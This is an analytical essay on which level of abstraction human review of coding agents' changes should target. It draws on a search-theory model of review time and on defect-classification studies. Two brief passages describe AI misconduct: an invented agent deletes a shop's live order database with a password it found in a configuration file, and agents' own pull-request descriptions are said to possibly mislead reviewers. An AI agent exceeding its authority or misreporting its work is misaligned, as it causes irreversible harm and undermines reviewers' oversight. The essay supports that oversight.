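# Which level of abstraction human review of AI-written software should target

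## The levels at which software can be wrong, and why human review is scarce

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The practice descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, but today it is lighter and part of everyday work. A developer posts a change, and a colleague reads it on screen, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for another version. Reviewers look for mistakes, but Houck argues in *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) that teams also rely on review to spread knowledge of the system and to train junior engineers.

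A growing share of code changes now comes from coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase, edit its files and run commands to complete a task. They submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for review before they join a project. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) put the output of one agent, OpenAI's Codex, at more than 400,000 pull requests in two months. People cannot read all of this carefully, so they must choose what to review. A common proposal is that they should review at a higher level than individual lines. *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), from LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, describes the developer's job as already shifting from line-by-line review to "validating intent".

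### How an agent's change reaches users

Suppose an online shop wants to offer refunds and gives the job to a coding agent. Someone writes a task description, perhaps only a sentence or two, saying that customers may return an item within 30 days for a refund. The agent then works for minutes or hours, reading the shop's code, editing files, running commands, looking at the errors and trying again. Some companies confine this work to a sandbox, an environment with no access to live systems. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal agent called RACER that works in a sandbox from pre-written instructions and retries when the build or the tests fail. Other agents run on a developer's own machine, with access to whatever passwords and keys are stored there.

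When the run ends, the agent submits a pull request. Reviewers see it as a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. A continuous integration (CI) server then builds the changed program and runs the project's automatic tests on it. Cynthia, Das and Roy, in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), found that peripheral developers, who are outside a project's core team, are more likely than core developers to merge agents' changes without running CI. Many projects also use an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the diff and comments on it. Chowdhury and Ferdous describe such reviewers as routine gatekeepers by now.

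After that, a person reads the pull request and decides whether to approve it. If they do, someone merges the change into the main codebase, and the change is deployed to users. Deployment often happens in stages. Meta, for example, releases new code to a small part of its systems first, and engineers watch the logs so that they can roll it back quickly.

A person can therefore check the task description before the run, what the agent is allowed to do during it, and the pull request afterwards. Anything the agent did to a live system during the run has already happened by the time the reviewer opens the diff.

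### Four levels, and authority

A description of software at a higher level of abstraction leaves out more of the detail in the individual lines of code. Four levels matter for review.

The specification describes what the software must do, in prose, tests or formal logic. Suppose the refund amount in the shop's task description is "the price of the item", and whoever wrote it forgot about discount codes. A customer who paid €60 for a €100 coat returns it and receives €100. The code follows the description exactly, and any tests based on the same description will pass.

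Architecture is the division of a system into parts and the rules for which parts may depend on which. The shop has one part for orders and another for payments, and all money must pass through payments, which handles bookkeeping and fraud checks. The agent writes code in the orders part that sends refunds directly through the bank's service. Refunds arrive on time and customers are content, but none of the refunds are recorded in the books or checked for fraud.

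An interface is the point where two parts of a program meet, including the assumptions each makes about the other. In a different version of the feature, the orders part sends a refund request to payments, waits five seconds for a reply, and sends the request again if none has come. The payments part treats every request as a new refund. When a reply takes longer than five seconds, the customer is refunded twice, even though each part works correctly on its own and passes its own tests.

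A line-level fault is a mistake that a reader can see and fix within a few lines. For example, if the agent writes "fewer than 30 days" where the rule was "30 days or fewer", the shop refuses every return made on day 30.

Besides the four levels of the code, a person can check the agent's authority, which is what it is able to do while it works: its credentials, its permissions and its access to live systems. For example, an agent might clear out some old test orders before it tries the refund feature, using a password from a configuration file that opens the live database as well as the test one. The shop would lose its order history. The pull request that follows may still be flawless at all four levels, because the deletion was a command and left no trace in the diff. To prevent the loss, somebody would have had to check before the run which passwords the agent could reach.

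There are no sharp borders between the levels. They differ mostly in how much a reader has to know to see a fault, and the size of the repair is a poor guide to the level. The agent's detour around the payments part is a design fault, but it is also a single call that a line-by-line reader would spot if they knew the shop's rule. The double refund takes perhaps three lines to repair (give each request a number, and ignore a number that has come up before), but nobody can see the fault in the code without knowing how the other part behaves.

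Researchers also classify faults differently. Some go by the stage at which the mistake was made, others by the code changed to fix it or by how the failure looked to users. One study could count a missing rule for discount codes as a specification fault and another could count it as a coding fault, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

### How common a fault is, and how much harm it does

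A count of faults at each level would show where most mistakes are, but not where people should look, because some faults do far more harm than others. The harm depends on how much money or data is affected, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and how long it goes on before someone notices.

The wrong comparison on day 30 is minor on every count. Customers complain within weeks, somebody corrects one line, and the shop pays the refunds it owed. The discount fault costs only €40 on the coat, but it may run until an accountant looks at the yearly figures, and by then the money is spread across thousands of bank accounts. The loss of the database is large and obvious within minutes, and recovery depends on whether the shop has a backup.

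The most common faults may not do the most harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's changes contain 95 single-line faults that cost €50 each and five interface faults that cost €20,000 each. The single-line faults would make up 95% of the faults but less than 5% of the cost. Real faults may not follow this pattern, since a wrong comparison in a password check is also a single-line fault and can open every account in the shop. We would need evidence to know whether serious harm mostly comes from faults at higher levels.

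Good evidence of that kind is scarce because the usual measures capture only part of the harm. Adams and colleagues track production incidents traced to a change, and reverts, which are changes that engineers later undo. A revert shows that somebody noticed a problem and was able to undo the change, but not what the code did in the meantime. Neither count includes faults that nobody has noticed.

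### Why reviewers' time is short

Gergely Orosz recounts in *The Pulse*, part of a newsletter on the software industry, that engineering directors began talking in January 2026 about the bottleneck moving from writing code to reviewing it. The largest body of data on this shift comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, a company whose analytics platform tracks engineering teams' code activity on GitHub, tasks in Jira, calendars, and use of AI tools.

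Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare what changed at a firm after adoption with what changed over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have developed in parallel without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects delay adoption by amounts that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

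Chen and Stratton's revision of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The German podcast episode *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample. Woodruff (2026) reports the results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After a firm adopts agents, lines of code rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Resolved Jira issues, a rough measure of finished work, rise by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline. The time from submission to approval rises by 56.1%. Pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review takes 58.5% longer, and comments per change increase by 38.6%. Earlier press reports give smaller increases, 30% for lines of code and 23% for pull requests, because they use a version from August.

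The firms tried to adjust. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour on coding fell by 22.7% and labour on review rose by 43.4%. Although 79.1% of the firms used AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Reviewers are also hard to swap for one another. On Woodruff's reading, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, and a company cannot hire that knowledge. The potential gains from faster review make shortcuts tempting. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

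The data cannot show where the harm lies. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, but Woodruff points out that a count of bug reports in Jira is very different from a count of outages, and that the paper has no data on incidents. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) reach a similar result with a different method in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They find that AI brings large gains on single tasks but smaller gains in the software that companies ship and people use. Across four big app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra AI work makes up for missing human work only to a small degree. The human steps therefore limit overall output.

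Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of significant lines in each change that a person merges rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. If both figures applied to the same changes, each developer would now be producing about three times as many lines as a year before. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of reviews pending. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at another company, whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer.

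In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it, 45% called review capacity the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an obvious interest in that answer. Among respondents, 67% said pull requests had grown, and 38% said review cycles had slowed since their teams adopted AI, against 25% who said they had sped up. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what a change does to the architecture and how far its damage could spread, which is a problem for the idea of moving reviewers up a level.

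A shortage of reviewers can lead to less thorough reviews as well as queues. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents came into use there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the reverse of what Chen and Stratton saw in firms. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider change in how people develop software. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* also relays one vendor's finding that the number of pull requests merged with no review at all rose by 31.3%, because, Osmani says, reviewers fell behind. Developers don't want to do much more review, either. Houck reports that they would ideally spend about 7% of their working time on it.

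Some researchers want to reduce reviewers' workload before any code is written. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues for binding agents to specifications so that less code, with fewer defects, reaches reviewers. The broader claim to test is that people should review the specification, architecture and interfaces of agent-written software and leave its individual lines to tests and AI reviewers. The claim gains support if most of the seriously harmful faults that automatic checks miss are in the specification, architecture or interfaces, and if people reviewing those find them. Line-level faults that pass every automatic check and then do great damage would count against it, as would evidence that people judge designs poorly. Harm that agents do through their authority is a separate problem for the claim, because reviewing the finished code at any level might not prevent it.

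## How to reason about where a reviewer's time does most good

Suppose a reviewer has one hour to review a coding agent's change. How they should divide it between the specification and the lines of code depends on four things at each level: the number of faults in a typical change (n), the share of them that every other check misses (the escape rate, e), the harm one fault does if it ships (h), and how fast a person finds such a fault by looking for it.

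### A model of one hour of review

The simplest assumption is that each minute of reading has the same small chance of turning up a given fault until it is found. The chance of having found it after t minutes is then p(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ (tau) is the average time it takes to find the fault. This chance is 63% after τ minutes and 86% after twice that. The expected harm prevented by t minutes of review at one level is n·e·h·p(t).

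*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) traces the formula to Bernard Koopman, who in 1946 wrote up the US Navy's wartime work on finding things at sea, such as an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. A ship that searches more or less at random keeps crossing water it has already covered, so each extra mile adds less than the one before. In Koopman's simplest problem, the target is in one of two areas, and the searcher has a fixed number of miles to divide between them. The best division makes the last mile equally useful in both areas, because otherwise the searcher could gain by moving a mile from one to the other. Koopman also found that the less promising area should get no miles until the search of the better one has used up its advantage.

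A code change can contain several faults, some more important than others, but the same calculation works with n·e·h in place of the probability that the target is in a given area. One more minute at a level prevents about (n·e·h/τ)·exp(−t/τ) of harm, and the reviewer should divide the hour so that this figure is equal at every level that gets any time. The following example uses invented numbers, with one unit of harm equal to the harm from an average line-level fault.

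| Level | Faults per change (n) | Escape rate (e) | Harm per fault (h) | Average time to find (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| Lines | 5 | 0.04 | 1 | 60 minutes |

Line-level faults are about 17 times as common as specification faults, but the tests catch nearly all of them. Without human review, line-level faults would do 5 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.2 units of harm per change, and specification faults would do 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.2 units. The first minute spent on the specification prevents about 0.08 units, compared with about 0.003 for the first minute spent on the lines. The reviewer should spend nearly 48 minutes on the specification before reading any lines, because until then each minute there prevents more harm. With a full hour, the best split is about 50 minutes on the specification and 10 on the lines, which prevents 1.19 of the 1.4 units, compared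 with 0.13 for an hour on the lines alone.

Suppose the tests are weak, so that 80% of line-level faults escape them instead of 4%. The best split becomes about 14 minutes on the specification and 46 on the lines. A reviewer who kept to the old split would prevent 1.76 units of harm instead of 2.87. Only the tests have changed, so the best level to review depends on what the other checks miss. Two teams that use the same agent may be right to review its work at different levels.

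Wagner built a fuller model of this kind for software in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006). It includes the cost of the checks and of repairing the faults they find. A fault that every check misses costs money only if someone triggers it in use, and that cost is the repair plus the damage to customers. Like the simple model, Wagner's model assumes that people repair every fault they find without adding new ones.

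Wagner also considers curves other than the exponential. A program that searches code for known bug patterns either recognises a pattern or doesn't, and more time makes no difference. For some faults the curve may be S-shaped, with little chance of success at first and then a steep rise. If people find line-level faults this way, perhaps because they first have to understand the code, ten minutes on the lines could be almost worthless, and a short review should stick to one level. Wagner says there are too few data to choose between the curves, and that a company would struggle to measure the quantities in the model. De Guenin raised a similar concern about search theory in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), where he wrote that the exponential assumption is fairly realistic for many military searches but has "definite drawbacks" in others.

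So I would not take the 50 minutes as advice to anyone.

The model is more useful for testing arguments, because anyone who argues for reviewing at one level has to show that faults there are more common, escape more often, do more harm or are quicker to find.

### The case for reviewing high

In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain argues that people should review specifications, plans and acceptance criteria instead of diffs. Jain runs Aviator, which sells tools to teams that work this way. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same argument, on the grounds that hardly anyone still inspects the assembly code a compiler produces. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler preserves the meaning of a complete program, while an agent has to make up whatever the description leaves out. One reader of Jain's essay objected that a full specification is harder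 to write than the code.

A more specific argument is that one wrong requirement produces many wrong lines. In Wagner's model, a fault in the requirements can cause further faults in the design, the code and the tests, and finding it early prevents them. But the number of wrong lines mainly determines how much work the repair takes, and an agent can rewrite hundreds of lines in minutes. The shop in the earlier example loses €40 on the discounted coat whether the refund calculation takes up one line or a hundred. Faults can also spread from low-level code. If every part of the shop calls the same function to round prices, one wrong line in that function affects every invoice. The argument is still a good reason to check the specification first, preferably before the agent starts, since otherwise the reviewer may spend an hour on code that is later thrown away.

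The strength of the tests matters more, but the agent often writes its own. If it has misunderstood the task, its tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five language models, mostly small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had the models solve programming tasks from three public collections, ten times each, kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, and then asked for tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

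Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose hard cases. They dropped any solution that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they kept the one that failed the fewest. The difference between 14% and 25% is more informative than either rate alone. They attribute the difference to language models basing new text on what they have already written, which makes a mistake in the code part of the evidence for what the tests should expect.

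The escape rate depends on how often the tests and the AI reviewer miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20% of line-level faults. If they miss faults independently, 4% get past both, as in the first example. If they miss all the same faults, 20% get past both, and the best split of the hour moves from 50 and 10 minutes to about 31 and 29. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, makes the same point about AI reviewers that share training data with the agent, and supports it with small experiments on planted bugs.

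In this calculation, shared errors are a reason to spend more review time on individual lines, although they are usually an argument for reviewing specifications. Konstantinou and colleagues expect tests to copy mistakes such as wrong boundary conditions, which are often line-level faults. An agent that writes "fewer than 30 days" may well add a test confirming that the shop refuses a return on day 30. A more direct conclusion is that somebody other than the agent should write the tests, or that a separate run should write them from the specification without seeing the code. *Consistency Meets Verification* describes a method for the latter.

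*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a method that generates code and tests separately and discards tests that the code contradicts. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, 28 required behaviour that was not in the specification.

Independent tests cannot recover a requirement that nobody wrote down. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed one or more requirements from the description of each of 49 small programming problems. For example, one description still asked for the unique elements of a list but no longer required them to be in ascending order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 then wrote five solutions to each problem, given only the shortened description and one test consistent with it. Claude's solutions passed that test 94.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1's passed 92.7% of the time. Among the solutions that passed, an average of 54.5% for Claude and 63.5% for GPT-4.1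 broke a removed requirement.

On more than 90% of the problems, a model's passing solutions either all broke a hidden requirement or all met every one, so running the agent again would rarely help. Some hidden requirements were impossible to guess. One description asked for the case of each letter to be swapped but left out that a text without letters should be reversed. The violation rates are therefore weak evidence of how often real descriptions leave out something important. But they show why the escape rate for an omitted requirement can be close to 1. The code and the tests lack the same information, and only someone who knows what the customer wanted can supply it.

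### The dispute over the cost of late correction

The best-known argument for checking specifications is that early correction is cheap. It goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who published on it in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His chapter *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, published by O'Reilly, cites reports from IBM, GTE, TRW and Bell Labs in the 1970s, in which a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as a change to the requirements. For small systems the ratio was about 5 to 1. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) kept the factor of 100 but added the word "often". It also said that a good architecture lowers the ratio even in large critical systems, because it confines most repairs to small modules.

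Laurent Bossavit, a former developer, looked for the data behind the claim and devotes a chapter of *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* to its history. His post *Diseased disciplines* follows one chart that many authors credit to a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady and use to show that a requirements fault costs more the later somebody finds it. Grady's own chart covered only faults found after release, and showed that they cost more the earlier they had arisen. In a 1989 article, apparently about the same study, Grady wrote that the study had not recorded repair times accurately and had used averages from other studies instead. Another popular chart cites the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" as its source. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, wrote in a newsletter that Bossavit found this was at most an internal training programme.

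*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) is the largest test of the claim that faults take longer to fix the later they are found. It uses records from 171 commercial projects between 2006 and 2014, in which developers logged their working time and the phases in which each fault arose and was removed. A typical requirements fault took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. A typical coding fault took 10 minutes in code review and 13 in system testing. The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning phase that survived until unit testing, which took three times as long to resolve.

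Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect is not a general law, though it may still hold for very large systems. Their projects were mostly small, with a median team of six or seven people, and all followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with checklists and repeated reviews. The records also stop before delivery, so they cannot be used to test Boehm's ratio for faults that customers find. They answer that the old reports showed steep increases well before delivery, while their own data did not. Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, found a mild increase in repair time among 7,000 faults in one safety-critical project. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery, so a fault found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase.

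For ordinary projects, then, a factor of two or three before delivery is easier to defend than a factor of 100. Even a real correlation would be hard to interpret because, as a commenter under Bossavit's post points out, faults that stay hidden for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any repair is slow. All these figures measure the work of repair, which agents are reducing, and leave out what the fault did to customers in the meantime. Even after the shop corrects its discount rule, which takes a minute, it can't easily get the money back.

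The argument also confuses reviewing early with reviewing at a high level of abstraction. A developer can catch a low-level fault, such as a wrong comparison, seconds after the agent writes it, while a customer may not notice a missing requirement until they try the finished program. Jones adds that early detection has its own drawbacks, since people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try the software. Evidence that design faults do more damage would better support high-level review. Wayne tentatively believes that they do, citing work by Dewayne Perry in which the faults that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and poor performance of the whole system. But Wayne had not checked the papers closely, and repair time is again only part of the harm.

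### The case for reviewing low

The easiest substitute for reading code is the agent's own description of its change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and could mislead reviewers on a large scale. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It used language models to score how close in meaning each description was to its diff, and the average was 0.94 for agents' pull requests and 0.93 for people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe the individual steps of a change better than people do, but are worse at summarising the whole pull request, which is the part a hurried reviewer reads.

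A description can also have a high similarity score and still be false. "Customers can return items for up to 30 days" is very close in meaning to code that refuses returns on day 30. In the model, an unreliable summary limits what a reviewer can find, however long they read. If the summary reveals only one specification fault in ten, the best split in the first example changes from 50 and 10 minutes to about 23 and 37. The same limit applies to a reviewer who reads the specification itself but doesn't know about the shop's discount codes.

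Another argument for reading lines is that a single faulty line can be catastrophic. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the faults caused about 90% of the downtime. They do not say at which level those faults were, but when harm is this skewed, the average harm per fault is a poor guide. The model can handle this if the dangerous lines get their own row. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the code which checks passwords, moves money or deletes data contains 0.02 faults per change, that half of them escape the other checks, and that each does 100 units of harm. Suppose also that a reviewer needs 10 minutes on average to find one, because there is little to read. If this code is added to the first example, it should get about 25 minutes of the hour, the specification 35 and the remaining lines none.

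Even Jain, who wants people to stop reviewing code, says that a person should always review new dependencies and changes to login logic or database schemas. Picking the right lines for human review is difficult. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) presents Spotlight, a language-model reviewer that selects the regions of a diff worth a person's attention and grades them by severity. Such a tool could save a lot of reading, but no person would see a dangerous line in a region it left out.

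Some design faults are visible only in the code. The refund feature that bypasses the payments part does what its specification requires, so neither reading the specification nor watching refunds arrive would reveal the bypass. Zietsman classifies such faults separately, along with half-finished moves from one design to another and departures from unwritten decisions. Once a team has written down a rule such as "only payments may contact the bank", a program can enforce it on every change, and the escape rate for that fault drops to almost nothing. For unwritten rules, someone who knows the system has to look at the code, though mostly at which parts call which others. Reviewing the architecture therefore involves reading some code, and a team that takes "review high" to mean "never open the diff" will miss these faults.

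This reasoning assumes that faults are accidental. Koopman's calculation requires a stationary target, and accidental faults do not move in response to the reviewer's habits. But someone who inserts harmful code on purpose can put it wherever reviewers have stopped looking, which makes the level that reviewers leave unread when they follow the model the most dangerous one.

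## Where faults lie in software written by people

Accidental faults do stay in the same places, and researchers have been counting them for about fifty years, nearly always in software that people wrote. The counts show how common each kind of fault is, and a few also show which kinds get past every check and do serious damage.

### How researchers sort faults

A defect taxonomy is a list of categories for faults. Researchers pick a sample of faults, define the categories, and have someone assign each fault to one. Any of these choices can change where the faults appear to lie.

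Most samples come from tracking systems, where testers and users report problems. Robert Glass explains in *Persistent Software Errors* (1981) that these reports also include hardware errors and requests for new features, so a researcher first has to pick out the real software errors. If tracking starts with testing, the count omits faults that the programmer caught earlier, such as a wrong comparison noticed a minute after typing it. Faults found in testing got past the earlier checks, and only faults found in live use got past every check.

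Category names can be misleading. Boris Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques* (1990) contains one of the best-known bug taxonomies, and CR-Bench, a benchmark for AI reviewers, still uses it. Beizer pooled 16,209 bugs from several sources.

| Beizer's category | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 8.1% |
| Features and functionality | 16.2% |
| Structure | 25.2% |
| Data | 22.4% |
| Implementation and coding | 9.9% |
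| Integration | 9.0% |
| System and software architecture | 1.7% |
| Tests | 2.8% |
| Other | 4.7% |

Requirements, features, integration and architecture together account for 35% of the bugs. Beizer's "structure" category covers faults in the logic inside a routine, such as a loop that ends too early, and mistaking it for architecture would raise the total to 60%. More than half of the "implementation and coding" category is faulty documentation, and the rest is typing errors and breaches of coding standards, so its 9.9% is far below the share of bugs that a programmer could fix within a few lines.

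IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification, which Ram Chillarege and colleagues published in 1992, classifies faults by how they are repaired. The programmer who fixes a fault picks one of eight types, such as "assignment" for a wrong value, "interface", or "function" for a fault that needs a formal design change. Programmers can choose the type fairly reliably because they have just made the repair, whereas they often have to guess the reason for a mistake. The shop's discount fault would fall under requirements in Beizer's scheme, but under assignment in IBM's if the programmer fixes it by replacing the list price with the amount the customer paid. A company could apply both schemes correctly and find most of its faults in the requirements with Beizer's and in the code with IBM's.

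Raters can also disagree about a single event. In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule set its clock wrongly and failed to reach the International Space Station. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes a later finding that the software "lacked that terminal count requirement", which would make this a specification fault. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists the flight among 55 incidents but does not class it as missing code, the category that includes missing requirements. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a mix-up of metric and imperial units, and Prokop classes this as faulty data. It would fit just as well under interfaces, since two teams had made different assumptions about the numbers they exchanged.

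### Counts of ordinary faults

The idea that most faults are design faults goes back to the 1970s. *An analysis of errors and their causes in system programs* (Endres, 1975) classified the errors that IBM found while testing its operating system DOS/VS. Endres traced nearly half of them to a poor understanding of the problem or of the rest of the system, although most of the repairs changed only one module. In the same year, Boehm and colleagues at the aerospace company TRW reported about 64 design errors for every 36 coding errors, a ratio that people still quote.

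At AT&T, by contrast, coding faults outnumbered design faults. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed developers about the problems that testers had reported in one release of a system with more than a million lines of code. Coding faults made up 18.2% of the reports, design faults 10.6% and requirements faults 4.9%. Most of the other reports were problems with the tests, duplicates or false alarms. But the developers often had trouble telling design faults from coding faults, so Perry and Stieg merged the two groups for a second survey. Since even people who had just worked on the system had this trouble, a ratio of 64 to 36 at another company does not mean much.

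In the second survey, developers chose one of 22 types for each design or coding fault. Perry and Stieg counted 49% as interface faults and 51% as implementation faults. They defined interface faults broadly, as any fault related to structures that a module uses but that lie outside it. These include race conditions (faults in the timing of access to shared data), bad error handling and misused data structures. Without these and four other types that need not involve a second part of the program, the share of interface faults drops to 36%.

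In the earlier *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, Perry and Evangelist found that 68% of the faults in a large real-time system were interface faults. Basili and Perricone found 39% in a medium-sized system. Both teams, and Perry and Stieg in their later study, nominally used the same definition of an interface fault. Perry was also developing a tool for managing interfaces, and he and Stieg say that one purpose of their study was to show how important such tools are.

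Their repair figures are more useful than the split. They sorted repairs into four bands by duration and assumed averages of 1, 3, 15 and 30 days respectively, which gives the last column here.

| Type of fault | Share of faults | Took six days or more to fix | Share of repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal functionality | 25.0% | 14% | 19% |
| Interface complexity | 11.4% | 27% | 13% |
| Unexpected dependencies | 8.0% | 38% | 11% |
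| Low-level logic | 7.9% | 4% | 4% |
| Design or code complexity | 7.7% | 39% | 13% |
| Race conditions | 4.3% | 28% | 6% |
| Language pitfalls | 3.5% | 6% | 2% |
| Error handling | 3.3% | 27% | 4% |

Low-level logic and language pitfalls, the clearest line-level faults, together make up about 11% of the faults and 5% of the repair time. Wayne remembered from Perry's work that unexpected dependencies between parts took much longer to fix. The largest type, "internal functionality", doesn't fit any one level because it covers anything a module did inadequately, whether the cause was a missing requirement or a wrong line.

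Line-level faults may have been rare in testing because people had already read the lines. At AT&T, three to five people had formally reviewed the code, and developers had tested each unit, before any of these faults entered the tracking system. The figures therefore don't show that reading the lines is unnecessary. For about 40% of the low-level logic faults, developers said the best prevention would have been to enforce the rules for code inspections and static analysis (programs that search code for likely mistakes). For all faults together, their most common answer, at 25%, was a walk-through of how the application's processes and data interact.

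Perry and Stieg acknowledge weaknesses in their survey. Developers returned 68% of the questionnaires. They answered anonymously and from memory, up to nine months after the repair, and management did not allow anyone to check the answers.

Researchers who look for the causes of faults also tend to find them outside the code. Nakajo and Kume found in 1991 that misunderstandings of hardware or software interfaces produced the two main patterns of error, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022). NASA (2013) describes a review in which most of 130 root causes were a poor understanding of the requirements or the design of a function or interface, not coding errors. These results only mildly favour high-level review, because a programmer who writes a wrong line has usually misunderstood something, and anyone looking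 for the root cause will tend to identify the misunderstanding rather than the line.

Li and colleagues studied bug reports from the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server in *Have Things Changed Now?* (2006). They used software to classify about 29,000 reports by their text and checked a smaller sample by hand. Semantic bugs, where the program does not do what its programmers intended, far outnumbered memory errors and race conditions. But a semantic bug can be a missing feature or a wrong comparison, so this count does not show which level of abstraction reviewers should target.

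### Studies that start from severe failures

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft addresses harm more directly. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), Lutz examined the errors engineers found during integration and system testing that could have had serious or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, which human mistake had led to it, and which weakness in the development process had made that mistake likely.

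In about half of these faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), a function existed but did not follow its requirements. The main human mistake behind them was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Errors that posed no danger more often came from the design phase. Lutz therefore supports the claim better than the plain counts do, because the dangerous errors came from the requirements more often than the harmless ones did.

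One of Lutz's figures doesn't fit the claim well, though. Conditional faults, which are nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit, were safety-related in 73% of cases. They have the same form as the shop's "fewer than 30 days". A reviewer could see such a value in a single line of code but would need to know the requirement to recognise that it was wrong, so reading only the specification or only the code would not be enough.

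Lutz and Mikulski later studied seven spacecraft after launch in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*. When an anomaly led engineers to change the requirements, the existing ones had rarely been wrong. The engineers mostly added new requirements to handle rare events or failing hardware. A reviewer who only checks whether each written requirement is correct would miss these gaps.

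Prokop's 55 incidents, from 1962 to 2023, all involve software already in use or on a test flight, and nine in ten are from aerospace. Prokop and two NASA teams judged that extra code could have averted the problem in 40% of them. Only ten incidents, or 18%, were ordinary programming errors. (The abstract gives 16%, but the list of incidents contains ten.) These findings support the claim, since checking each existing line rarely reveals missing code.

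Ordinary programming errors account for 18% of the incidents on Prokop's list, 43% of the fatal ones and 8% of the deaths. Three of the seven fatal incidents were such errors, in the Therac-25 radiation machine, the Patriot missile system and an infusion pump. In the Patriot, rounding errors built up in the clock the longer the system ran, until it failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. The three errors account for 33 of the 403 deaths. That share is low largely because the Boeing 737 MAX accounts for 346 deaths, and Prokop classes its response to a faulty sensor as missing code.

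"Missing code" is also a judgement made in hindsight. In 2007 the computers of F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Prokop wonders whether anyone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a test under realistic conditions would have been a better way to find the problem. Someone reading the specification might well have missed the problem too.

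*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) provides the evidence most at odds with the claim. It examines a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a smaller error and then handled it badly.

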